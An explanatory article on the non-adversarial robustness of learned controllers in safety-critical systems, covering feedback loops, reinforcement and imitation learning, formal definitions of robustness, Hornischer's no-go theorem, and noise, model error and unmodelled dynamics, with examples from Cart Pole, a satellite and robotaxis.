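# Non-adversarial robustness of learned controllers in safety-critical systems: what it means and how it is measured

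## Learned controllers and feedback loops

A controller is the rule a machine uses to turn measurements into actions. It sets how far a car turns its wheels, how hard a satellite spins up a flywheel, or how much insulin a pump delivers. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules by hand from equations. A learned controller, often a neural network, is instead trained on recorded data or in a simulation. Its non-adversarial robustness is, roughly, how well it keeps meeting its requirements when nobody is attacking it but sensors are noisy, parts wear, or conditions differ from those in training.

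By late 2026, learned controllers were driving taxis and, in tests, flying a fighter jet, and one had rotated a satellite in orbit. Judging how robust they are requires some terms from control engineering, most of which can be explained with a toy problem.

### The loop

*Cart Pole* is a simulated balancing problem in Gymnasium, an open-source software library for training controllers. A pole swings freely on a hinge at its foot, which is attached to a cart on a track. The task is to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. As when balancing a broom on a palm, this means moving the base towards the side the pole is falling to.

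The plant is the physical system under control, here the cart and pole together. Its state is the set of numbers that determines, along with whatever acts on the plant from then on, how it will move: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle changes. An observation is what the sensors report about the state. An action is what the controller does to the plant, in Gymnasium's version a push of fixed force to the left or the right. A disturbance is any influence on the plant that the controller did not choose, such as a draught or a bump in the track. The controller, or policy, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In time steps numbered t, the whole arrangement reads:

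x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t)

u(t) = policy(y up to t)

The first line describes the plant, where the current state x, the action u and the disturbance w determine the next state. The second describes the sensors, where h picks out the quantities they measure and v is the measurement error. The third describes the controller, which may use past observations as well as the latest one because a single observation often leaves out part of the state. For example, one photograph of the pole shows its angle, but finding its speed takes two photographs in succession.

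Each action changes the state, the state changes the next observation, and that observation determines the next action. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a standard textbook on feedback, defines a system as closed loop when its parts form such a cycle and open loop when something breaks it. A cart that followed a fixed timetable of pushes would run in open loop, and the pole would soon fall. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the robotaxi company Waymo, likens open-loop simulation, in which engineers replay recorded traffic, to stepping into a video, because the other cars move but do not react. Small steering errors can look harmless when a test checks them one recorded moment at a time, but in closed loop each step starts from the error left by the previous one.

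Gymnasium simulates a frictionless track with no draughts. Every run begins with all four numbers close to zero, so the pole is almost upright, and the policy receives their exact values. In the equations, w and v are zero and f is the same function that the policy trained on. This is the nominal condition, which designers assume but a real plant never exactly meets.

### What feedback does to errors

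An even simpler plant shows why engineers use feedback. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in centimetres, with x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and let the policy be u(t) = −k·y(t), where the gain k sets the strength of the correction. With a perfect sensor, no wind and k = 0.5, the error halves at every step. If a crosswind pushes the car 1 centimetre sideways per step, the car drifts a metre in 100 steps without feedback, but with feedback the error levels off at 2 centimetres. If there is no wind but a worn steering motor delivers only four fifths of each correction, the error shrinks by 40% per step instead of 50%, so it still approaches zero.

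This policy acts on the error itself, whatever the cause, without describing wind or wear. This is why FBSwiki counts robustness to uncertainty among the key properties of feedback. In his lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2019) lists the ability to make good systems from bad components as a property of feedback. However, feedback corrects only errors that the sensors detect. If the camera's estimate of the lane centre is 10 centimetres too far left, the same policy will steer the car 10 centimetres too far left and hold it there.

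Feedback can also create errors. A correction that is too strong overshoots, and a late one may still push the car left after it has crossed to the left side. The lane example behaves as follows in still air, with different values of k and the policy acting on either the current or the previous measurement.

| Strength k | Current measurement | Measurement one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Error halves each step | Car weaves, and the swings shrink by about 29% a step |
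| 1 | Error gone after one step | Car weaves forever, with swings of constant size |
| 1.5 | Error changes side and halves each step | Swings grow by about 22% a step |
| 2.5 | Error changes side and grows by 50% each step | Swings grow by about 58% a step |

At k = 1.5, the delay alone determines whether the car settles or leaves the road. The same effect makes an amplified guitar howl. Scientific American's *What causes feedback in a guitar or microphone?* explains that sound from the loudspeaker reaches the guitar and adds to its vibrations, which build up if there is too much amplification.

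Measurement noise enters by the same route. Each step adds −k·v(t) to the car's position, so a stronger correction removes real errors faster but also moves the car more in response to noise. Åström names instability and the injection of noise as the bad properties of feedback, and gives an example of how a demonstration can hide instability. The plant in his example is unstable without control, and the controller contains a term that exactly cancels the instability on paper. The output follows a command smoothly, but a small steady push on the plant makes the output grow without limit. Åström adds that many papers and books mistakenly show only the response to commands.

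### How a controller comes to be learned

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After each action the learner receives a reward, a number that rates the result. A run from a starting state to a stopping point is an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward per episode. In *Cart Pole* the reward is 1 for every step, and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* points out that the designer specifies what counts as success but not how to achieve it. Since an untrained policy drops the pole repeatedly, most training happens in a simulator, a program that computes f in place of the real plant.

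Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a controller in this way to turn InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, to a chosen orientation and hold it there. Once a second, the network takes in 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rotation rates and the speeds of three internal flywheels, and returns a torque command for each wheel. The reward was highest within about 1 degree of the target, moderate on the way there and negative when the satellite turned away, with a deduction for fast rotation. Training began with a run of 500 million steps, or nearly 16 years of flight at one step a second. The simulator included sensor noise that the team had measured in a vacuum chamber and increased by a fifth, and it varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% around their nominal values.

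The network first controlled the real satellite on 30 October 2025. It took 114 seconds to bring the error below 1 degree on every axis and keep it there. InnoCube's gyroscopes measured the error, and the satellite has no star tracker to check them against, so the result applies to turning relative to a starting orientation, not to absolute pointing. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes another network trained in simulation and used in space. It replaced the standard motion control of Astrobee, a free-flying robot aboard the International Space Station.

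A policy can earn a high reward and still exceed limits on its behavior. To prevent this, designers can add a cost constraint, which caps a quantity such as speed, heat or force, and look for the policy that earns the most reward within that cap. The cap can apply to the average over an episode or, more strictly, to the value at every instant. InnoCube's constraints applied at every instant. Shortly before the first test, the team limited rotation to 20 degrees per second about each axis, and a monitoring program, the Safety Cage, would switch off the learned controller as soon as it exceeded that rate. The original network had trained without this limit and might have exceeded it on a long turn, so Djebko and colleagues trained it further with the limits in place.

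Imitation learning does not use a reward. An expert does the task, a recorder stores what the expert observed and did, and training fits a policy that gives the expert's action for each observation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company once relied heavily on such data from human drivers, and has since collected far more from its own driverless cars. The weakness of imitation comes from the closed loop. A skilled person keeps the pole within a degree or two of upright, so the recordings contain almost no examples of recovering from eight degrees. The learned policy pushes slightly differently from the expert, the pole drifts to eight degrees, and the policy must act in a situation its training data barely covers.

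In many designs, a neural network estimates from camera images where the lane, the runway or the pedestrian is, and a conventional controller acts on the estimate. The network's mistakes are then part of v in the equations. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee in the United States, traces such mistakes to gaps in the training data, a bias towards common cases, and accidental cues, such as the snow in the background that one system relied on to tell bears from dogs. Unlike the jitter of a gyroscope, a mistake of this sort lasts as long as the scene does, so averaging over successive images will not remove it, and the controller will steer according to the wrong estimate.

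Working systems mix these methods. Waymo's driving software, the Waymo Driver, uses learned models to combine camera, lidar and radar data and to propose the car's path. Waymo trains these models partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo found that models able to reason about an unusual scene, such as a police officer's hand signals, are too slow for real-time control, so they supply hints while a faster part of the system steers.

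### When control is safety-critical

The National Academies define a system as safety-critical when its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. They treat risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting. The tolerable level can be very low. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

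Learned controllers are entering safety-critical settings with different degrees of supervision. In July 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 in tests from Eglin Air Force Base (DARPA, 2026). A pilot in the cockpit can take over with a switch. Waymo carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, and its cars had driven more than 200 million miles that way by August 2026.

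A simulator can reset after a failure, but a real car cannot undo hitting a pedestrian, and an average score over many trips can hide it. Suppose one driving policy scores 90 on each of 1,000 trips, while a smoother one scores 95 on 999 trips, then crashes on the last and scores 0. The second policy has the higher average, 94.9 against 90. Designers can reverse the ranking by subtracting points for a crash, but the penalty has to exceed 4,905 points, and they cannot determine from driving data whether a penalty of that size is right.

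Typical accuracy figures from machine learning are also on the wrong scale for judging the risk of rare disasters. A National Academies committee notes that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, while safety standards provide for critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one mislabelled image seldom causes an accident, but the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close with statistical learning alone.

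In December 2025, Waymo reported that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. But ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city that had them, and as of mid-November it was still offering rides on city streets.

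## What it means for a controller to be robust

Waymo's cars have had few serious crashes, but three of them drove into a construction zone. Whether their software counts as robust depends on what should stay the same, under which changes, and how much loss is acceptable. Control engineers have long specified such conditions. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, in the chapter *Uncertainty and Robustness* of their textbook *Feedback Control Theory*, call a controller robust with respect to a characteristic, such as stability, if that characteristic holds for every plant in a given set. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, give a definition with blanks for the system, the property, the set of perturbations and the measure of invariance. They argue that if the property and perturbations aren't specified, calling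 a whole system robust can mean only that its designers handled the tradeoffs well.

### The four-place definition

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, worked out a definition of this kind for machine learning. The target T is whatever must stay stable, usually a measure of performance. The modifier M is what varies. The domain D is the set of values M may take, and the tolerance α is the largest acceptable change in the target. T is robust to M if

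for all m in D, d(T, T given do(M = m)) ≤ α

where d is a measure of the distance between the original target and the target after the change. The expression do(M = m) comes from the mathematics of causation. It means that someone sets M to m and lets everything that depends on M respond, which differs from picking out past cases in which M happened to equal m. Suppose a taxi company sends its driverless cars only to easy streets when it rains hard. Its records might show the cars doing as well in heavy rain as in sunshine, but the comparison mixes the effect of rain with the effect of easy streets. The formula asks how the cars would do on the same streets if it rained. Nobody has to carry out the intervention for the claim to be true, as long as the target would stay stable if somebody did.

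For a controller that balances the pole in *Cart Pole*, one way to fill the four places is:

| Place | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Average number of steps before the episode ends (at most 500) |
| Modifier | Force of each push |
| Domain | 80% to 100% of the nominal force |
| Tolerance | A loss of 25 steps |

Suppose the controller averages 500 steps at full force, 495 at 90%, 480 at 80% and 310 at 70%, with no unexpected drops in between. The claim in the table is then true. It becomes false if the domain extends down to 70%, or if the tolerance shrinks to 10 steps. It may also become false if the target changes, for example to the pole's largest lean, which could triple while the pole stays up. The figures for force don't show whether the claim holds when the modifier is a sensor delay. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared 17 methods of training robust policies and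 found that the kind of change a method was meant for did not reliably predict where it did well. Saying only that the controller is robust doesn't imply any particular result, so no experiment could refute it.

When the target is a score, the distance d in the formula treats a rise the same as a fall. A controller that averages 400 steps on a frictionless track and 500 on a slightly sticky one would fail a tolerance of 25 because it improved. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, adapt the definition so that only a fall in performance counts, which suits controllers better. The score also varies between episodes, so d has to compare averages or another summary, such as the worst episodes.

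A controller that performs badly under all conditions is a harder problem. A policy that always pushes left drops the pole after about ten steps. Doubling the pole's mass changes that by a step at most, and disconnecting the sensors changes nothing, because the policy ignores them. The policy satisfies the claim in the table for any modifier, since it can lose only about ten steps. Scores that divide performance under a perturbation by nominal performance have the same defect, and this policy would score close to a perfect 1.

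Freiesleben and Grote accept that robustness, as they define it, is relative to how well the model did to begin with, so they say that analyzing it makes sense only once the model does well enough under training conditions. Control engineering avoids the problem by setting an absolute requirement. In *Uncertainty and Robustness*, a controller has robust performance if every plant in the set is stable and meets a fixed performance specification. The policy that always pushes left would fail this test on the nominal plant. For a safety-critical controller, the absolute requirement usually matters more, because a car that drives equally badly in all weather is dangerous to pedestrians. A relative tolerance is still useful for finding out which changes hurt a controller that has met the absolute requirement.

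### Rare conditions and changed conditions

Freiesleben and Grote put no restriction on where the variation comes from. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, define non-adversarial robustness more narrowly. They treat each image as the result of the objects of interest, the surroundings, the sensor, and any later processing such as compression. Each of these has a probability distribution, and together they determine the distribution of images. For them, non-adversarial robustness concerns images from the tail of that distribution, where the surroundings, the sensor or the processing take values with a probability below some small threshold. They treat a change in the distribution itself as a separate matter, which they call distribution shift.

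They look at the tail because a model can have a low average error and still fail in rare conditions. To test for this, they propose a soft intervention, in which the tester replaces the usual distribution of one cause, such as weather, with one that produces a lot of snow, and leaves the other causes alone. This makes snow more common in the sample without changing any assumption about how often it falls on the road.

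Under both definitions, snow in a place where it seldom snows is a test of robustness. Drenkow and colleagues use snow in Egypt or Florida as an example of a rare sample, while Ben Braiek and Khomh call such snow a natural shift and count it under non-adversarial robustness. Drenkow and colleagues point out that if the assumed distribution gives snow a probability of zero, a test set that contains snow is a distribution shift. The label therefore depends on what the engineers assumed about the climate, and two teams could classify the same snowfall differently.

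Drenkow and colleagues treat taking the same car to a new country as a clear distribution shift, since the signs, languages and landscape all change at once. Under the four-place definition, it is an ordinary robustness question with the country as the modifier. However, if the engineers start from a distribution that covers forty countries, a small country among them is a rare sample from that distribution rather than a shift.

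A worn actuator fits the narrower definition worst, because the causal chain of Drenkow and colleagues ends in an image and a label and does not include a motor. Someone could add one, but would then have to decide whether the distribution describes a fleet or a single car. Across a fleet of ten thousand cars, a steering motor that delivers four fifths of its nominal force is a rare sample. For the car that has it, the weak motor is a lasting change that affects every trip until a mechanic replaces the part. In control engineering, a worn actuator is a central case. *Uncertainty and Robustness for SISO Systems* (Schuster, 2023) defines a robust control system as one that is insensitive to differences between the actual system and the model its designers used.

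Any definition based on rare samples has a further problem in a closed loop, because the controller affects which situations occur. An eight-degree lean that is rare in an expert's recordings may be common under the policy trained on them, so whether it counts as rare depends on which controller is running. The definition of Drenkow and colleagues can still work for causes outside the loop, such as gusts or sensor faults, but not for the states the loop produces.

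From here on, non-adversarial robustness means keeping performance within a stated tolerance over a stated range of ordinary variation, including both rare events and lasting changes. Chen and colleagues use the term "robustness" similarly broadly for learned policies, though they also include attacks. Ordinary variation excludes changes that someone chooses in order to make the controller fail, but it includes other people's reactions to the controller, which Freiesleben and Grote discuss as performativity. For example, if drivers learn that robotaxis always yield and begin to cut in front of them, the traffic has changed because of the controller, but nobody is trying to cause a crash.

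The broad sense has three drawbacks. First, a domain lists conditions without measuring how often each occurs, as a distribution would. Freiesleben and Grote treat every condition in the domain equally, so a single condition can make a controller count as not robust, however unlikely that condition is. Second, someone has to choose the domain, and a manufacturer could include only the conditions its controller already handles. Third, the broad sense applies one word to problems with different remedies. More winter driving on the same roads may fix a weakness in snow, but a car that moves to a country with other traffic rules may need a different policy.

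### Related notions

*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of several hundred papers, concludes that robustness is ill-defined and that researchers use related terms inconsistently. The properties these terms refer to are easiest to tell apart in controllers that have one and lack another.

In its standard sense, generalization is good performance on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. A *Cart Pole* policy that reaches 500 steps from ten thousand new starting positions generalizes well, but it is not robust to delay if it drops the pole as soon as the measurements arrive one step late. The policy that always pushes left is robust in the relative sense but does not generalize, because it does badly on new cases too. Some of the papers that Tocchetti and colleagues surveyed instead define generalization as a small gap between training error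 and test error, and by that definition the always-left policy generalizes perfectly.

Researchers also use the term out-of-distribution generalization for good performance on data from a different distribution than the training data. This is close to robustness, but Freiesleben and Grote object that the term doesn't specify which other distribution is meant or how large a drop in performance is acceptable, which are two of the four places.

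Stability is a property of one particular loop and means that errors in it die out instead of growing. With up-to-date measurements and a correction strength of k = 1.9, the car from the lane example is stable, because its error changes side and shrinks by 10% at each step. If the steering motor delivers 10% more than the command, the effective strength becomes 2.09 and the error grows by 9% at each step. This controller is therefore not robust to a small change in the motor, whereas with k = 0.5 the motor could deliver almost four times the command before the loop became unstable. A controller can also be robust without being strictly stable. In *Cart Pole*, every push has the same force, so no policy can hold the pole still and the loop never settles, but a policy can keep the pole within a few degrees of upright for a wide range of masses and lengths.

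Engineers speak of robust stability when the property that must persist is stability itself. In *Stable or robust*, Jen draws a broader distinction between the two concepts. She describes robustness as the persistence of a feature under perturbations that often differ in kind from those of stability theory, including changes to how a system is organized.

Reliability has at least three meanings. Engineers commonly use it for the probability that a device works without failure for a given time under given conditions. A robot cart that has run for a year in a windowless warehouse may be very reliable in this sense and still lose its way when someone installs a skylight. A car that drives equally well in sun, rain and snow is robust to weather, but it is not reliable if its computer crashes once a week whatever the weather. Alderson and Doyle treat reliability as robustness to component failures,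 which makes it one kind of robustness. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, instead treat robustness as one part of reliability, along with accuracy under training conditions and the way people use a model's output.

Resilience usually refers to recovery after performance has collapsed. A walking robot that falls on every patch of ice and gets up again is resilient without being robust to ice. A good *Cart Pole* controller may keep the pole up under every condition in its domain, which makes it robust, but it has never learned to raise a fallen pole because the episode ends when the pole falls.

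An adaptive controller changes while it is in use. With k = 0.5, the steering policy tolerates a worn motor without changing, so it is robust but not adaptive. Another controller might estimate the motor's strength from the car's response and adjust k once an hour. After a sudden loss of strength it would eventually steer well, but the car could leave the road in the meantime. The two properties can be hard to tell apart from a controller's behavior, because a policy that uses past observations can recognize a weak motor within seconds and compensate for it while its parameters stay fixed. Chen and colleagues list online adaptation and training on varied simulators among the ways of closing the gap between simulation and reality. A controller that adapts slowly would fail a test that starts measuring immediately after the change, but would appear robust in one that starts an hour later.

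### Hornischer's no-go theorem

Many definitions of robustness for neural networks require that a decision stay the same under any input change smaller than some fixed size. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proved that this requirement is impossible to meet in full for most interesting decisions. The simplest version of the theorem has three premises:

- The realistic inputs are path-connected, which means that it is possible to change any one of them continuously into any other while passing only through realistic inputs.
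- Two inputs count as similar if the distance between them is below a fixed radius ε.
- A trustworthy behavior is robust, so if the system shows it on one realistic input, the system also shows it on all similar ones.

It follows that the system shows a trustworthy behavior either on every realistic input or on none.

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at constant speed and decides whether to brake based on its distance from the obstacle. Suppose it brakes at 30 metres but not at 80, and that braking is robust within a radius of 1 metre, meaning that whenever the car brakes at one distance, it also brakes at every distance within 1 metre of it. Then it brakes at 30.5 metres, so it also brakes at 31, and after 100 such steps it brakes at 80, which contradicts the assumption. A smaller radius only adds steps. The argument does not require the decision not to brake to be robust. It also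 applies to camera images, because successive images differ only slightly as the car drives towards the obstacle.

If the inputs are not path-connected, the same argument applies within each cluster of inputs that a chain of short steps can link. This does no harm when every input in a cluster calls for the same decision. For example, a machine that sorts steel balls of 10 and 20 millimetres can have a robustness radius of 2 millimetres around every ball it sorts. Distances to an obstacle have no such gap, and giving the car a memory does not create a useful one. Memory separates inputs where the car is already braking from those where it is not, but a chain still links all distances in the second group. To be robust around every input, the car would therefore have to start braking at every distance or at none.

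Hornischer's main theorem does not need the assumptions about paths and distances. It uses four principles that apply to every trustworthy behavior, and the table lists them for braking. "Robustly" means on all relevantly similar inputs, however similarity is defined.

| Principle | Applied to braking |
|---|---|
| Factivity | If the car robustly brakes on an input, it brakes on that input. |
| Robustness | If the car brakes on an input, it robustly brakes on it. |
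| Countermodels | If there is an input on which the car does not brake, there is one on which it robustly does not brake, such as an empty road. |
| Moore-closure | If braking is trustworthy, so is the behavior "brakes, or robustly does not brake". |

The last principle is named after the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzling sentences of the form "p, but I do not know it". Under this principle, a tiny change in the input should not easily make a trustworthy car brake. An input is settled if the car either brakes on it or robustly does not brake on it. On an unsettled input, the car does not brake but would brake on some similar input.

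Suppose that an unsettled input exists. By Moore-closure, being settled is a trustworthy behavior, so Countermodels applies to it, and there must be an input that is robustly unsettled. All inputs similar to this one are unsettled, so the car does not brake on any of them. By Factivity the input itself is unsettled, so the car brakes on some input similar to it. This is a contradiction, so no input can be unsettled. Therefore, if the car brakes on any input similar to a given one, it brakes on the given one too, and by Robustness it brakes on everything similar to the given one, so the decision has no boundary anywhere. Hornischer adapted the proof from Fitch's paradox, an argument in the theory of knowledge that if every truth can be known, then every truth is already known.

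Anyone who wants decisions with boundaries has to give up one of the principles or weaken the notion of robustness. Hornischer examines two ways of doing so. The first lets the radius depend on the input. Suppose the car brakes whenever the obstacle is less than 50 metres away. At 30 metres the decision has a margin of 20 metres, and at 49.9 metres only 10 centimetres, but every braking decision has some margin. This non-uniform robustness satisfies all the principles except Countermodels, which fails because every input around the unsettled one, exactly 50 metres, is settled.

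Non-uniform robustness is too easy to achieve. A typical neural network is a continuous function, so if the car brakes whenever the network's output exceeds 0.9, every braking decision has some margin, however badly the network was trained. That margin may be smaller than the computer's rounding error. Requiring a minimum margin would make the radius uniform again, and the theorem would apply again. On a connected set of inputs, braking and not braking also cannot both have a margin everywhere. In this example, the decision not to brake has no margin at 50 metres.

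The other way uses probability. The engineer places a distribution around each input, with similar inputs likely and distant ones unlikely, and calls a decision robust if the controller would make the same decision on inputs drawn from that distribution with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.7. Suppose the distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres. At 45 metres, the probability of braking is over 99%, so the decision is robust. At 49.5 metres, it is only about 60%, so the car brakes but the decision is not robust. This notion is stronger than the non-uniform one because a network can fail it.

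The theorem still applies to probabilistic robustness, because the proof needs only a weak form of Factivity. Hornischer gives a small example with two states in which a nontrivial behavior is robust, but the example again violates Countermodels. The braking rule above violates the Robustness principle instead, since its decisions in the last metre before the boundary are not robust. Using a threshold also means that two behaviors can each be robust when their combination is not. Braking and staying in lane might each have a probability of 0.8 and so count as robust, while the probability of doing both is only 0.6. Hornischer connects this with the lottery paradox, in which each ticket will very probably lose although one must win. He regards the probabilistic notion as promising but unfinished.

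### Continuous actions

Hornischer's theorem is about behaviors that a system either shows or does not show. Many controllers instead output a quantity, such as the force on the brakes. Suppose a car brakes with full force at 30 metres or less, not at all at 80 metres or more, and with a force that falls steadily in between. Any two distances less than 1 metre apart produce forces that differ by less than 2% of the maximum. The chain of half-metre steps still leads from 30 to 80 metres, but each step changes the force by only 1% of the maximum, and the full change builds up over 100 steps. With a tolerance above zero, a controller can therefore have a uniform radius and still respond to its surroundings.

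Continuous actions avoid the theorem only in part, because it still applies to yes-or-no questions about them. For example, the answer to whether the car brakes with more than half its maximum force changes at 55 metres, so it cannot stay the same throughout any fixed radius around that point.

A decision boundary often matters little for safety. Designers want the car to stop before the obstacle on every input in the domain, which would make this outcome trivial in Hornischer's sense. The target in the four-place definition can be this outcome instead of the decision. A *Cart Pole* policy has to switch from left to right somewhere, and a little noise near the switching point will change its choice. Either push may be good enough there because the next one can correct it, so the number of steps the pole stays up may be robust even though the decision is not.

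Continuity can even be dangerous when steering between two safe options is the worst choice. Suppose a car can pass a box in the road on either side, and its policy steers left if the box is slightly right of centre and right if it is slightly left. If the steering angle depends continuously on the box's position, there must be a position at which the car drives straight into the box. An abrupt switch between left and right avoids this, but noisy measurements near the switching point could reverse the choice at every step, and the car would again go roughly straight ahead. The controller therefore has to choose a side, store its choice and keep to it. Noise in an early measurement may then determine which side the car takes, but its clearance from the box will be nearly the same either way.

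## Noise, model error and distribution shift

A robustness claim has to specify what varies, and almost anything in a feedback loop can vary. It helps to sort ordinary variation by where it enters the loop, how long it lasts, whether the designers' model could have represented it, and whether the controller caused it.

### Where variation enters the loop

Chen and colleagues group the changes that may affect a learned policy by six sources, and write each as a new probability distribution for some part of the loop. The table uses the notation introduced so far, with a prime on whatever has changed.

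| Source | Change to the loop | Physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | x(t+1) = f′(x(t), u(t), w′(t)) | A heavier load |
| Observation | y(t) = h(x(t)) + v′(t) | A gyroscope with an offset |
| Action | The plant receives u′(t), which depends on u(t) and perhaps on x(t) | A worn steering motor |
| Reward or cost | r′(t) replaces the reward r(t), or c′(t) the cost c(t) | A contact sensor that misses some collisions |
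| Latency | The policy receives y(t − d), the plant receives u(t − d), or the time between actions varies | An overloaded onboard computer |
| Scene or task meaning | h changes, sometimes along with f and the reward | Evening light, or an object in a new place |

Chen and colleagues freeze each policy's parameters after training and then test it. Five of the six sources can affect a frozen policy in use. The exception is reward or cost. A frozen policy does not learn from either, so corrupting them during a test changes the recorded score but not the motion of the plant.

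Errors in the reward signal matter a great deal during training. For example, the smooth driving policy that crashes on one trip in 1,000 ranked below the safer policy only if the penalty for a crash exceeded 4,905 points. If the crash detector misses one crash in five, the penalty has to exceed about 6,130 points. A controller that keeps learning in use remains exposed to such errors. A monitor like InnoCube's Safety Cage, which switches the controller off according to a measured rotation rate, is exposed to similar errors, although these are really observation errors in a second controller.

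A change of scene or task is a poor test of robustness if nothing the policy observes depends on the change. If someone moves the cup that a robot arm is supposed to grasp, and the camera shows the new position, a robust policy should reach for the cup there. If no observation depends on the new position, the policy can succeed only by luck.

Faults in different parts of the car can have identical effects. In the lane example, a motor that delivers four fifths of each correction and a sensor that reports four fifths of each deviation both give x(t+1) = (1 − 0.8k)·x(t). A motor that always adds a centimetre to the right has the same effect as a steady crosswind. A mechanic who needs to know which part is at fault may not be able to tell from the car's path alone.

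### Noise and lasting errors

RobustRLlib, software by Chen and colleagues, draws a new random value for sensor noise at every step. It keeps a sensor offset constant for a whole episode and redraws random physical parameters only when the simulator resets.

Averaging reduces noise because independent errors partly cancel. If the readings from a car's position sensor scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the average of 25 readings scatters by only 2 centimetres, because the scatter is divided by the square root of the number of readings. But if every reading is 10 centimetres too far left, the average is too. Averaging also adds delay when the car is moving. The mean of the last 25 readings describes where the car was 12 steps ago, and this delay can make a control loop unstable.

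A gentle correction acts much like a filter, because each new reading moves the car only a little. With sensor noise of standard deviation σ, the car's position in the lane example eventually has a standard deviation of σ·√(k/(2 − k)). The next table compares two correction strengths, with each disturbance acting alone.

| Strength k | Sensor noise, 10 cm | Sensor offset, 10 cm | Crosswind, 1 cm per step |
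|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Car scatters by 5.8 cm | Car sits 10 cm off centre | Car sits 2 cm off centre |
| 0.1 | Car scatters by 2.3 cm | Car sits 10 cm off centre | Car sits 10 cm off centre |

Weakening the correction cuts the effect of noise by more than half, does not change the effect of the offset, and makes the effect of the wind five times as large. A designer who tested only with noise would therefore choose the weaker correction, which performs badly in wind.

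A policy with a memory can use past readings to compensate for some lasting errors, such as a weak motor, but not for a constant offset b in the only position sensor. The readings y(t) = x(t) + b satisfy y(t+1) = y(t) + u(t) + w(t), the same equation as for a car with a perfect sensor. No processing of those readings can reveal b, so the car needs a second sensor or a landmark to detect it.

This distinction differs from a more common one between uncertainty about the model and inherent randomness, which *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) calls epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A delivery robot's load may vary randomly from trip to trip but stays constant during each trip, so filtering within a trip does not reduce this variation.

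Lasting errors also make tests less informative than they look, because an episode of 1,000 steps samples 1,000 values of the noise but only one load. Chen and colleagues ran 20 test episodes per condition. If one trip in 100 has an unusually heavy load, a random sample of 20 trips has an 82% chance of including no such load, however long each trip is.

### Parameter error and unmodelled dynamics

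Parameter error means that a model has the right equations but the wrong numbers. A model can also leave out behavior that no choice of numbers would reproduce, which engineers call unmodelled dynamics. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) defines this as the case in which the plant lies outside the set of models the designer considered.

Suppose the designer of the lane controller uses the model x(t+1) = x(t) + g·u(t), where g is the strength of the motor. A worn motor is a parameter error, because setting g = 0.8 describes it perfectly. A one-step delay is unmodelled, because no value of g can reproduce it. Training on many simulated cars with g between 0.5 and 1.5 would expose the policy to weak and strong motors but not to delay. With k = 1, all the simulated cars would settle, but a real car with the delay would weave forever.

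Adaptive controllers were an early attempt to deal with parameter error by learning during use. By around 1980, theorists had proved that several such schemes were stable even if the designer did not know the plant's parameters, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the form of its equations. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) examines what happens when the assumed form is wrong.

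Their simulated plant had the transfer function, a formula for its response at each frequency,

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The designer's model contained only the first factor. The second factor describes a part of the plant that reacts about 15 times as fast and leaves slow signals unchanged, so omitting it seems harmless. The controller had one gain for the command and another for the measured output. It adjusted each gain at a rate proportional to the product of the tracking error and the signal that the gain multiplies.

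In one run the command was a constant 2, and a disturbance of 0.5·sin(8t) affected the output. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but the feedback gain, which started at 0.65, kept drifting for several hundred seconds until the loop became unstable. The gain drifted because the adjustment rule multiplies the measured output by the error, and the disturbance is present in both. A wave multiplied by itself has a positive average, so the rule keeps increasing the gain for as long as the disturbance lasts. If the model were complete, this would not destabilize the loop, because a plant consisting of the first factor alone is stable at any feedback gain. With the second factor included, a short calculation gives a stability limit of about 17 for the gain.

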